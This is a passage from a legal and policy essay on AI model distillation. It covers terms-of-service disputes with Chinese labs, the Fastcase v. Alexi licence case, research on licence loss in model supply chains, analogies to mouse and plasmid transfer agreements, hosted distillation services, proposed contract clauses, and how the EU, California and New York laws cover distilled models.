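In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was distilling its models, and that accounts linked to DeepSeek's employees had sent queries through other companies' services to hide their source. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of breaking its terms of service using thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million of Claude's responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Anthropic had attributed 16 million exchanges to the other three companies combined.

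By August, American officials had threatened sanctions over distillation. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in a joint advisory (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). Three weeks later, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

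Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* notes that Anthropic alleged a breach of its terms, did not accuse the companies of anything definitively illegal, and asked for a coordinated American response. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also said the conduct undermined US export controls and called for "rapid, coordinated action" by companies and policymakers. The terms let Anthropic describe the conduct as wrong, but it looked to governments and other companies for a remedy.

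A property right can help a claimant obtain a large settlement. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a copyright suit over pirated books. A developer suing a distiller would probably have no such property right, and might have trouble finding the defendant.

The right defendant may become harder to identify. *License to Distill*, by the investment firm Variant, treats a suit by Anthropic as hypothetical and describes two ways for a distiller to obtain answers without opening an account. A middleman can resell access to Claude and record every session, or ordinary customers can sell their own sessions, perhaps through a browser extension. The distiller would then be in company D's position, having promised Anthropic nothing.

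### The Chinese reply

Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, published one reply to Anthropic's distillation accusations in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that distillation is a widely used way to compress models. He attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and called them an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had also defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July.

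The reply is correct about the technique, which Anthropic calls legitimate and uses on its own models. It does not address the allegation about false accounts. It also leaves the contractual question open, because a company can break a promise by doing what everybody else does.

In July Beijing made the opposite accusation, that American companies train on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). Many leading Chinese models have licences that allow this, so an American company could often do it without breaking any terms.

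### Distillation between American developers

American developers also learn from each other's models. When Elon Musk testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk said that AI companies generally did this to one another, and when pressed for a direct answer said, "Partly." The Allen Institute for AI has disclosed that it used GPT-4o's answers to train OLMo 2. Google denied a 2023 report that it had trained its chatbot Bard on text from ChatGPT. Henderson and Lemley cite a news report that a prominent researcher resigned from Google over the matter and soon returned.

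No reported suit over distillation followed any of these episodes. An American company would be much easier to sue than a Chinese one, because it has assets in the United States and its engineers could be made to testify. The difficulty of reaching foreign defendants therefore can't be the only reason for the lack of lawsuits. Other reasons probably include doubts about whether courts would enforce the terms and the risk that a developer would have to disclose its own training data.

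### Controlling access instead

OpenAI blocked its API in China in 2024. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. If Anthropic has correctly estimated how much its newer detection methods have reduced harvesting, such measures achieve more than a threat to sue.

A developer can take these steps without proving anything to a court, and they work even against companies that would ignore a judgment. But they only reduce the number of unauthorised students. If a company has already trained S1 on stolen answers, blocking its accounts does not force it to test S1, accept an audit or withdraw the model.

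### A signed data licence in court

The closest dispute over a signed contract is *Fastcase v. Alexi*, which concerns data for legal research. Fastcase publishes American court decisions in a searchable database. Alexi, a Toronto company, originally sold legal memos that research attorneys wrote with the help of AI, according to Fastcase's complaint. In December 2021 Fastcase agreed to supply Alexi with case law and daily updates. Under the main restrictions, which the law firm Proskauer (2025) quotes, Alexi could use the data for "internal research purposes", but not for "commercial purposes" or any purpose "competitive with Fastcase".

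Alexi later launched a subscription service that lets customers question a chat program and open the full text of cases. In October 2025 Fastcase's parent company sent a notice of breach. Fastcase stopped the updates in December and sued. According to LawFuel's *Clio's Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*, Fastcase wants damages, a permanent injunction, and the destruction of the trained data and model weights. A would want the same kind of deletion order against S1.

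LawNext's *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High-Stakes Fight* (2026) sets out the arguments, which would also come up in a dispute over a distilled model:

- **What counts as internal.** Fastcase says research is not internal when customers direct it. Alexi says that only its own software searches the database, and that the contract never required a human to do the research.
- **What counts as commercial.** Alexi says Fastcase always knew that it sold memos for profit, so the ban cannot cover every paid product. It says the clause was meant to stop it reselling the database.
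- **Whether the notice was clear.** The contract gave Alexi 30 days to fix a breach. Alexi says the letter did not identify the features that Fastcase now objects to, so it could not know what to fix.
- **Whether Fastcase had accepted the use.** Alexi says a Fastcase executive gave it permission to display case text, and that nobody objected for years.
- **Why Fastcase acted.** The contract gave anyone who bought Alexi an option to purchase the full archive without restrictions. Alexi says Fastcase's new owner, Clio, wanted to get rid of that option. Fastcase replies that its motive is irrelevant if Alexi broke the contract.

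A hospital could rely on the first of these arguments if it distilled S1 for "internal" use and then let patients ask it questions. A could avoid the dispute by stating who may use S1 and who may see its answers. It should also object promptly when it learns of a breach, in a notice that names the model, the clause and the required repair. A developer that starts enforcing a safety term only after a distiller becomes a serious competitor may face the argument about motive.

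Alexi asked for an emergency order to restore its access to the data. The judge refused in December 2025 because the harm Alexi described was "too speculative" and not supported by enough evidence. The refusal left Fastcase free to withhold the data while the case continued, though it did not decide who had broken the contract. A developer that cut off B's access to T would have a similar advantage.

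The court scheduled a hearing on both sides' main motions for 8 July 2026, and no ruling had been reported as of early December. Court decisions are in the public domain, as T's answers probably are, so a win for Fastcase would give A a useful example of a contract restricting the use of material that neither side owns. LawNext suggests that if Alexi wins, the lesson for licensors would be to state any restriction on AI use clearly.

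### Two disputes over downloaded models

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model for military use. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and called the result ChatBIT. Meta said the use was unauthorised and violated its policy, which forbade military applications. Meta could not cut off the researchers' access because they already had the weights.

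A few days later Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. Meta could therefore waive its policy against military use for users it trusted, but it could not enforce the policy against others.

The second dispute ended better for the licensor. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, released a model called Composer 2 without saying what it was built on. A user found an identifier in the software's traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Kimi's licence, a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently.

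A Moonshot employee publicly questioned whether Cursor had complied with Kimi's licence. Cursor then acknowledged that it had started from Kimi and added its own training, and a co-founder said it should have mentioned this at the launch. Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and said it had used Kimi through an authorised partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. Whether or not Cursor had breached the licence, public embarrassment led it to disclose its use of Kimi within days.

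Cursor had a reputation to protect, and the identifier revealed that it had used Kimi. Composer 2 also contained Kimi's weights in altered form, which gave Moonshot's engineers more to examine than a student model trained only on Kimi's answers would have. A small company that distilled Kimi and renamed the result would be harder to catch and less worried about publicity.

### How common usage restrictions are

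Most models on Hugging Face have no usage restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,704,180 models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. It found that 12.1% used a licence with behavioural-use clauses, the usage restrictions found in the BigScience and Llama licences. This must be a percentage of the licensed models, because the study also reports that 61.5% had open-source licences, and 61.5% of all the models would be more than a million. About 79,000 models therefore had usage restrictions, less than 5% of the total.

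Restrictions are more common among popular models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, checked the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026. Of these, 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy mentioned in their documentation or licence, and 61.4% had permissive open-source licences.

Few developers can tell whether users obey their licence restrictions. McDuff and colleagues note that scanning software can find code that uses a restricted model but is poor at showing what the code is used for. They recommend new tools for tracking compliance, including a channel for the public to report violations.

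### How often the terms disappear

A team at Queen's University in Canada has measured what happens to licences as people reuse models. The first study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), covered 9,112 models with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face. The team searched GitHub for Python programs that named one of the models, and checked that each program loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. They then compared the model's licence with the licences in the program's files, using rules about which licences are compatible.

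The researchers could classify the licences at both ends of 362,424 links between a model and an application, and 128,568 of those links (35.5%) broke the rules. Each link counts separately, so a model that 1,000 applications use counts 1,000 times. In 109,214 of the violations, the model had a machine-learning licence, a category that covers most licences with usage restrictions, and the application had a permissive one.

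The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules used. The European Commission's compatibility rules, written for ordinary software, flagged only 3.2% of the same links. The researchers' own rules suit AI better because they include the duty to pass on usage restrictions. But many programs name a model and leave each user to download it from Hugging Face. The program's author may then never distribute the model, and BigScience's duty to pass on restrictions applies only to someone who does. The 35.5% is therefore a better measure of how often users see no trace of the restrictions than of how often licences are breached.

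The team's follow-up paper, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains that each ran from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. The researchers call it "license laundering" when a later item in such a chain acquires a definite licence, or when one kind of licence replaces another. Among chains with a known licence at every stage, machine-learning licences carried over from model to application only 4.2% of the time. For example, StarCoder is a code-writing model whose licence has usage restrictions. Of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence, 314 dropped its terms.

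The step from dataset to model is closer to distillation, since the model learns from the data and need not contain it. Machine-learning licences carried over to the model 55.8% of the time. In the 2025 study, only 3.9% of datasets whose licence requires derivatives to keep the same terms led to a model with such a licence. Some developers who dropped those terms may believe that training on a dataset does not create a derivative, and they may be right, for the reasons that make S1 hard to classify.

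People often fail to meet even the lightest licence duties. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 4,077 models labelled with the MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licence, which require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice. Of these models, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 5.75% of applications kept the notice from a model that had supplied one properly. The label on a model's page may tell a careful reader which licence applies, but A would find it harder to show that C had notice of a custom safety term if C received the model without the licence text.

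These studies probably understate the problem for distilled models, because they can only trace declared links. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face list their training data. If C trains S2 on S1's answers and doesn't say so, S2 looks unrelated to S1. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage problem", because later users cannot tell whether a model's safety behaviour came from another system.

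### Developers that dropped their restrictions

Several major developers have moved from custom licences to permissive ones. DeepSeek released V2 and V3 under its own licence, which included usage restrictions, but in January 2025 it released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed people to distil it. Alibaba's first Qwen licence prohibited using the model's outputs to improve other large language models, but most Qwen models now use Apache 2.0. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026. Its terms for earlier Gemma models had required anyone distributing them, or models distilled from them, to pass on its restrictions.

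| Developer | Earlier terms | Later terms | What a distiller no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Own licence with usage restrictions | MIT, from R1 | Pass on the restrictions |
| Alibaba | Own licence that barred using outputs to improve other models | Apache 2.0 for most Qwen models | Avoid training on the outputs |
| Google | Gemma terms that covered distilled models | Apache 2.0, from Gemma 4 | Pass on the restrictions, or delete the student if Google ends the agreement |

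The licence changes apply only to the newer models. A student distilled from Gemma 3 is still a derivative under the old terms, and its developer must pass on the restrictions. The developer of a student distilled from Gemma 4 has no such duty, but must still meet the terms of any other model whose weights the student started from, as with DeepSeek's students built on Qwen and Llama.

Some developers publish a usage policy alongside a permissive licence. Alibaba has one for Qwen, but the models' documentation and licences do not mention it, so a person who downloads a model may never see it. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy could bind anyone, even if users were given better notice of it. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use the work, does not require users to accept it before receiving a copy, and lists all the conditions for redistribution. A separate ban on certain uses would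 conflict with permission the licence has already given.

A developer that added the ban to Apache 2.0 could no longer call the licence open source, because the Open Source Initiative's definition forbids discrimination against fields of use, including weapons work. Developers therefore have to choose between usage restrictions and the open-source label. The label is attractive because programmers and company lawyers already know the standard licences, whereas a custom licence needs a separate review. Several strong models are available under permissive terms, so a company that dislikes A's safety conditions can distil one of those instead.

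## Closed distribution and statutory duties

A public licence weakens as copies of the model spread to people who never dealt with its developer and may never see the terms. A developer can avoid this by controlling every transfer itself, as large biological repositories do with mice and DNA. Alternatively, a legislature can attach legal duties to a distilled model no matter who holds it.

### How mice and plasmids stay under contract

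Customers of The Jackson Laboratory, the world's largest supplier of research mice, agree to its *General terms and conditions* (2025) by accepting a shipment. They may use the mice only for their own internal research and never in people. They may breed the mice, but any strains they produce stay under the same terms.

The terms allow some transfers. A customer that crosses a Jackson mouse with an outside strain, or engineers a new trait into it, may give the result to a research collaborator. The customer may send unmodified mice only to a contract laboratory working on its behalf, which may not breed them. A cross between two Jackson strains counts as unmodified. By the same logic, a merge of two students of T would stay under A's strictest terms.

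Before any transfer, the customer must confirm that the recipient is already a Jackson customer. If not, the customer must either sign an agreement with the recipient that is at least as strict and bans commercial use, or ask Jackson to arrange the transfer. The Jackson Laboratory's *Agreement to Conditions of Use and General Terms* has a simpler rule that nobody may provide the mice to any third party for any use. The 2025 wording, which allows some transfers, is probably easier to obey because scientists who work together need to share animals.

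Jackson also passes on conditions set by others. Universities donated many of its strains, and each strain's page lists any extra terms. According to Bubela and colleagues, Jackson sends such mice to a company only after learning that the company and the donor have signed an agreement.

Jackson's terms define "customer" to include anyone who obtains its products "directly or indirectly". This definition cannot bind a scientist who gets a mouse from a friend and never sees the terms, so Jackson depends on its customers to check each recipient. Its terms let customers inspect Jackson's facilities but do not mention inspections of customers' colonies.

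Addgene, a non-profit repository, distributes plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry genes into cells. According to Addgene's *Technology Transfer*, a scientist orders online and confirms in a short form that they understand the terms. Addgene then sends the agreement to the scientist's institution and ships the plasmid only after an authorised person approves the agreement. The scientist's form deals with the problem in the Kurtz case, where the people handling the bacteria may not have known the rule.

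An institution that deposits a plasmid with Addgene signs only once, because its deposit agreement acts as its signature on every later transfer agreement for that plasmid, as Leeson explains in *The MTA at Addgene*. Addgene is not a party to those transfer agreements, so the depositor has a direct contract with each recipient. A usually has no such contract with C.

Standard terms keep approval fast. Bubela and colleagues note that Addgene does not let institutions edit its agreement. Approval takes an average of one business day for institutions that accept the terms in advance for all future orders, and four for those that return a signed PDF. From 2004 to 2023, Addgene handled 784,795 agreements with 8,798 organisations in 111 countries.

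Signed agreements also did not stop CRISPR/Cas9 genome editing from spreading. The first papers on the technique appeared in January 2013, and Addgene sent out more than 23,000 related plasmids in about 18 months (Kamens (2014), in *Addgene*).

Most of these plasmids come under the UBMTA, which bars informal sharing, but according to Addgene's *Can I share materials with another researcher outside of my lab*, a colleague can order the same plasmid from the repository. Scientists therefore have much less reason to break the rule. Nobody knows how many still do, because the count of agreements doesn't include informal sharing.

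### Keeping the student on a platform

Cloud companies already offer something similar for distillation. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service* describes an early-access product in which Gemini 3.1 Pro is the teacher and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash is the student. Google must approve each customer's project, and access lasts for an initial 30 days. The customer uploads up to 50,000 prompts, the teacher answers them, and Google trains the student. The finished student goes into a model registry on Google's platform, where the customer sends it questions. The documentation describes no way to download the weights.

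In return for this loss of control, the customer gets a student that learns from the teacher's raw reasoning, which ordinary API customers usually cannot see, as well as its final answers. A could likewise offer B a better student in exchange for keeping it on A's servers.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers distillation through its Bedrock service. AWS's terms of May 2026 forbid customers to generate content "for the express purpose of training an AI model" unless the service permits it. The terms also forbid extracting a model's weights. Customers can therefore distil inside Bedrock where AWS allows it, but would generally breach the terms by using Bedrock's answers to train a model elsewhere.

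Hosting changes how each of the five obligations works. The table assumes that A runs the platform and that B has agreed to let A see what happens there.

| Obligation | Student on A's platform | Student that B has downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Usage restriction | A can block requests or close the account | A has to discover the misuse and then sue |
| Notice | A learns of the student when B starts the training job | B has to report it |
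| Testing | A can keep the student offline until it passes | B can release it untested |
| Audit | The training data and logs are already on the platform | An auditor has to get them from B |
| Withdrawal | A switches the student off | B deletes its own copy, and other copies survive |

That assumption is often wrong, because the company that hosts a student model may not have developed its teacher. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation* lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 among the teachers. Under AWS's terms, the teacher's developer cannot access a customer's customised model, and AWS will access it only to run the service or comply with the law. AWS may tell the developer about a customer's use of its model, but may not share the customer's content.

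Customers have good reason to want this privacy, since a student may have learned from their business records. But Anthropic could not test such a student or read its training data without the customer's help. If A distributes T through a cloud company, A needs a separate agreement that lets the cloud company run the tests and report failures.

### Six clauses for a distillation agreement

Anthropic's terms on Bedrock, dated August 2025 and reproduced in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, already contain some of what A would want. Customers may not train competing models without Anthropic's express approval, and they must answer reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service. The terms do not mention testing or registering a student model. A could add six clauses, here in plain words:

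1. A student is any model that B trains on answers or probabilities it knowingly took from T or from another student. Any model that B makes by changing a student's weights, or by merging them with other weights, is also a student.
2. B will train and run every student on A's platform or with a host that A and B have both approved. B will not copy a student's weights anywhere else or give them to anyone.
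3. Before a student answers its first outside user, B will enter it in A's register, naming its teacher, its starting model, the sources of its training data and a responsible person. B will update the entry within 14 days of any further training.
4. B will run the agreed safety tests before release and after each round of further training, and will send A all the results. A may not block a student that passes.
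5. B will not use a student for weapons work or unapproved clinical use, or knowingly let anyone else do so. B will put the same ban in its customers' terms and state there that A may enforce it.
6. If a neutral expert finds that a student fails an agreed test, or that someone is using it for a banned purpose, B will switch it off within 48 hours and keep it off until the expert is satisfied. This clause and the fifth continue after the agreement ends.

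The agreement would also need the audit and record-keeping terms described earlier.

The second clause closes distribution. It is also the clause a court is most likely to find too close to copyright, because it controls copying and distribution. A can reduce that risk by never giving B the file.

A company that finds the second clause too strict could borrow from BioBricks Foundation's *The Open Material Transfer Agreement*, which allows research and commercial use and under which recipients tell the provider about onward transfers if asked. An AI version could let B pass on a student as long as B registers each recipient and gets a signature first. A would lose the power to switch the student off but would still know who had it.

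A should also check the clause on liability. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock limit each side's damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for duties to cover third parties' claims. *DistillGuard* suggests that $50 of queries may be enough to distill a model, and a customer that spent that much would owe at most $50 in damages for breaking the ban on distillation. The terms still let Anthropic ask for an injunction. If A keeps a limit like this, it should exempt the six clauses and set an agreed sum for breaking them.

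### Where the closed design stops working

Closed distribution depends on nobody outside the agreement having the weights. Suppose 100 companies each download a student model, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Hosting the students instead of letting companies download them leaves fewer copies to steal, but a break-in at the host could expose every student at once.

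A also has to decide what happens to B's promises after a leak. Under the UBMTA, the agreement ends when the material becomes generally available from other sources, and the recipient is then bound only by the least restrictive terms on offer (NIH). That rule is sensible for a reagent that anyone can order from a catalogue, but in a safety agreement it would mean that one leak released every company that had signed. A should keep the ban on weapons work in force after a leak, because obeying it is no burden to B. The hosting rule would be harder to justify once B's competitors could download the same model for free.

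Even if B keeps S1's weights private and only hosts it in a product, C can collect 5,000 of its answers and train S2 on them. B can limit the number of questions per user and forbid bulk collection, but a patient competitor could spread its questions across many accounts. Once somebody publishes the answers, company D can use them as before.

Some platforms make this easier by giving the customer the teacher's answers. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a second service, in which the teacher is GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the students are Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. When training ends, the customer's storage contains the student's weights and a file of the teacher's answers to every prompt. The customer can export the weights and run them anywhere. A closed platform would have to withhold both the weights and the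 file.

B could also easily choose another teacher, since Google offers that second, open distillation service on the same cloud platform as the closed one for its own strongest models. B would accept A's conditions only if T were enough better than GLM, or enough cheaper to use, to make up for them. Even on the open service, a student built on Gemma 3 weights would come under Google's older Gemma terms, but B could avoid them by starting from Qwen 3.

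### What closed distribution costs

B would depend on A for as long as it used S1. OpenAI launched a hosted distillation service in 2024 and charged the same to train and run a distilled model as any other fine-tuned model (OpenAI). It is now closing its self-serve platform for such training. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, new customers lost access on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Student models already on the platform will run only until OpenAI retires the models they were built on. The retirement date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano was 23 October 2026, about 18 months after the date in the model's name.

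OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but reserves the right to act faster for safety reasons. A would want the same power. A hospital that had spent a year getting approval for a diagnostic student model would see that power as a serious risk. It might also be unable to send patients' records to an outside server. B could ask A to promise a minimum period of service and to allow early shutdown only on a neutral expert's finding.

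Researchers would lose more, because an outside researcher with access only to a hosted student could test its answers but could not study its internal signals, train it further or run the provenance tests that need weights. Budathoki and colleagues could measure how distillation weakens refusals because they had the weights of published models. A could give selected researchers access, but it would then be deciding who could scrutinize the student.

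A hosting rule also brings A revenue from every question S1 answers, so competitors would reasonably suspect that A adopted it for the money. The rule would also let A see how successful B's product was. Letting B use an approved independent host would weaken both objections. Addgene can act as a neutral repository partly because it does not compete with the laboratories that deposit plasmids.

### How the law counts a distilled model

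Laws on advanced AI mostly decide which models they cover by the amount of computation used in training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for a language model is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The EU's AI Act puts basic duties on anyone who provides a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and publishing a summary of its training data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

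The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, count the computation used to generate synthetic data towards the total, including the computation a teacher model uses to generate answers for its student. This adds little, because a teacher with a trillion parameters would need only about 10¹⁹ FLOP to generate 5 million tokens. The recitals do not mention the teacher's own training, which used most of the computation.

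Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. If B trains Alibaba's Qwen on T's answers, B is modifying Qwen, but its training run will almost never use that much computation.

The Commission's template for the public summary of training data deals with distillation more directly. Providers must state in it whether they trained on synthetic data and, if so, which general-purpose models on the market generated it. This legal duty of notice applies whether or not the provider has a contract with the teacher's developer. It is much like the third of A's clauses but applies only to companies that count as providers.

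The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety chapter lets a company do a lighter assessment of a model it can show is as safe as one it has already assessed and understands well. That could help a large developer that distils its own models. Safety behaviour often weakens in distillation, so the comparison should rest on tests of the distilled model rather than on its origin.

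California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and any later modifications to a preceding model. T's training compute would therefore count toward the total for a fine-tuned copy of T. It would not count toward S1's total, because S1 has its own weights and its training run did not include T's. The law in effect makes the same distinction as the UBMTA, between things that contain the original and things made by using it.

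Developers covered by SB 53 must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

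New York's legislature tried to close that gap in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made from one of these by "knowledge distillation" if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. The Act's definition of distillation included training on the larger model's output, so it could cover D's model as well as S1, even though D has no contract.

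But the duties fell only on "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. A start-up that spent $10 million on a student model would have had no duties, even though the model counted as a frontier model. The distillation clause therefore mainly covered the smaller models of already large companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including a $500 million revenue test. That test would also exempt most distillers from the heaviest duties.

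The table applies the thresholds to four student models. The cost estimates assume a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and rents for $2 an hour.

| Student | B's training run | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, existing weights, four passes over 5 million tokens of T's answers | About 10¹⁸ FLOP, under $2 | B has no provider duties | Not covered | Not covered |
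| 70 billion parameters, existing weights, 10 billion tokens of answers | About 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about $6,000 | B has no provider duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| 8 billion parameters, from scratch, 15 trillion tokens | About 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about $1 million | Basic duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| 100 billion parameters, from scratch, 17 trillion tokens | About 10²⁵ FLOP, about $14 million | Basic and systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Covered, but B has duties only if it is a large developer |

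Chae and colleagues make the same point about open models in general, noting that the EU and California rules on disclosing safety risks apply mainly to models above the computing thresholds. Thresholds spare hobbyists and small laboratories from paperwork, and computation used to be a reasonable guide to ability. Distillation makes it a weaker guide, because a student benefits from T's training without repeating it. The European Commission can partly address this by designating a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities and number of users, but it would first have to notice the student.

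The sanctions that American officials threatened in 2026 would punish foreign companies for distilling without permission, but would not require anyone to test the resulting models.

### Statute or contract

Henderson and Lemley argue that courts have good reasons to refuse to enforce many AI terms of use. In their view, such terms discourage good-faith research, restrain competition and give companies something like a copyright in material that nobody should own. They accept that developers would have fewer ways to prevent misuse without the terms, but they want statutes, "not private fiat", to separate good uses of AI from bad ones. They also warn policymakers not to rely on the terms until courts have tested them.

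The strongest practical argument for their position is that a law against a harmful use applies regardless of where a model came from. If a statute forbids making sexual images of real people without their consent, a prosecutor has to prove what the defendant did with the model, but not that the model learned from T, that the defendant saw a licence, or that a flow-down clause remained binding through four transfers. Henderson and Lemley cite *People v. Sol Ecom*, a 2024 lawsuit whose complaint describes people modifying open models to make such images. The suit was brought under California's unfair competition law, not a model licence.

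A statute can also impose duties because a model was distilled from another, as New York's distillation clause did, but the state would then face the same problem as A in proving that one model came from the other. A law based on a model's tested capabilities would avoid that problem and would also cover dangerous models that were not distilled.

Their objections apply more strongly to some of A's six clauses than to others. The hosting rule restrains competition and limits research, so a legislature would have good reason to be suspicious of it. The duty to test S1 has little effect on either, but A would choose the tests, and the public would have no say in whether they were the right ones.

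Laws against harmful uses also usually apply only after someone has done the harm. They would not require B to test a medical student model before release or to tell A that the model exists, and the laws that do impose such duties hardly apply to three of the four students in the table. A contract can cover a student that cost less than two dollars to train. It can also require a test for a flaw that A found in T last week, which no legislature could do in time.

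The two approaches can work together. California's AI Transparency Act, which Henderson and Lemley discuss as an example of lawmakers relying on licence terms, requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to include hidden labels in what their systems produce. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require by contract that the licensee preserve the system's ability to add these labels. The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed this ability. The state can penalise a provider that fails to do this, so the provider has a reason to enforce the term even against a good customer.

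The Act covers licensed systems, so a student trained on such a system's output would probably fall outside it. A legislature could write a similar rule requiring anyone who sells distillation from a frontier model to use contracts that require testing and registration and ban weapons work. B could then no longer avoid those terms by switching to another commercial teacher in the same market, but it could still download an open teacher and distil it on its own computers.
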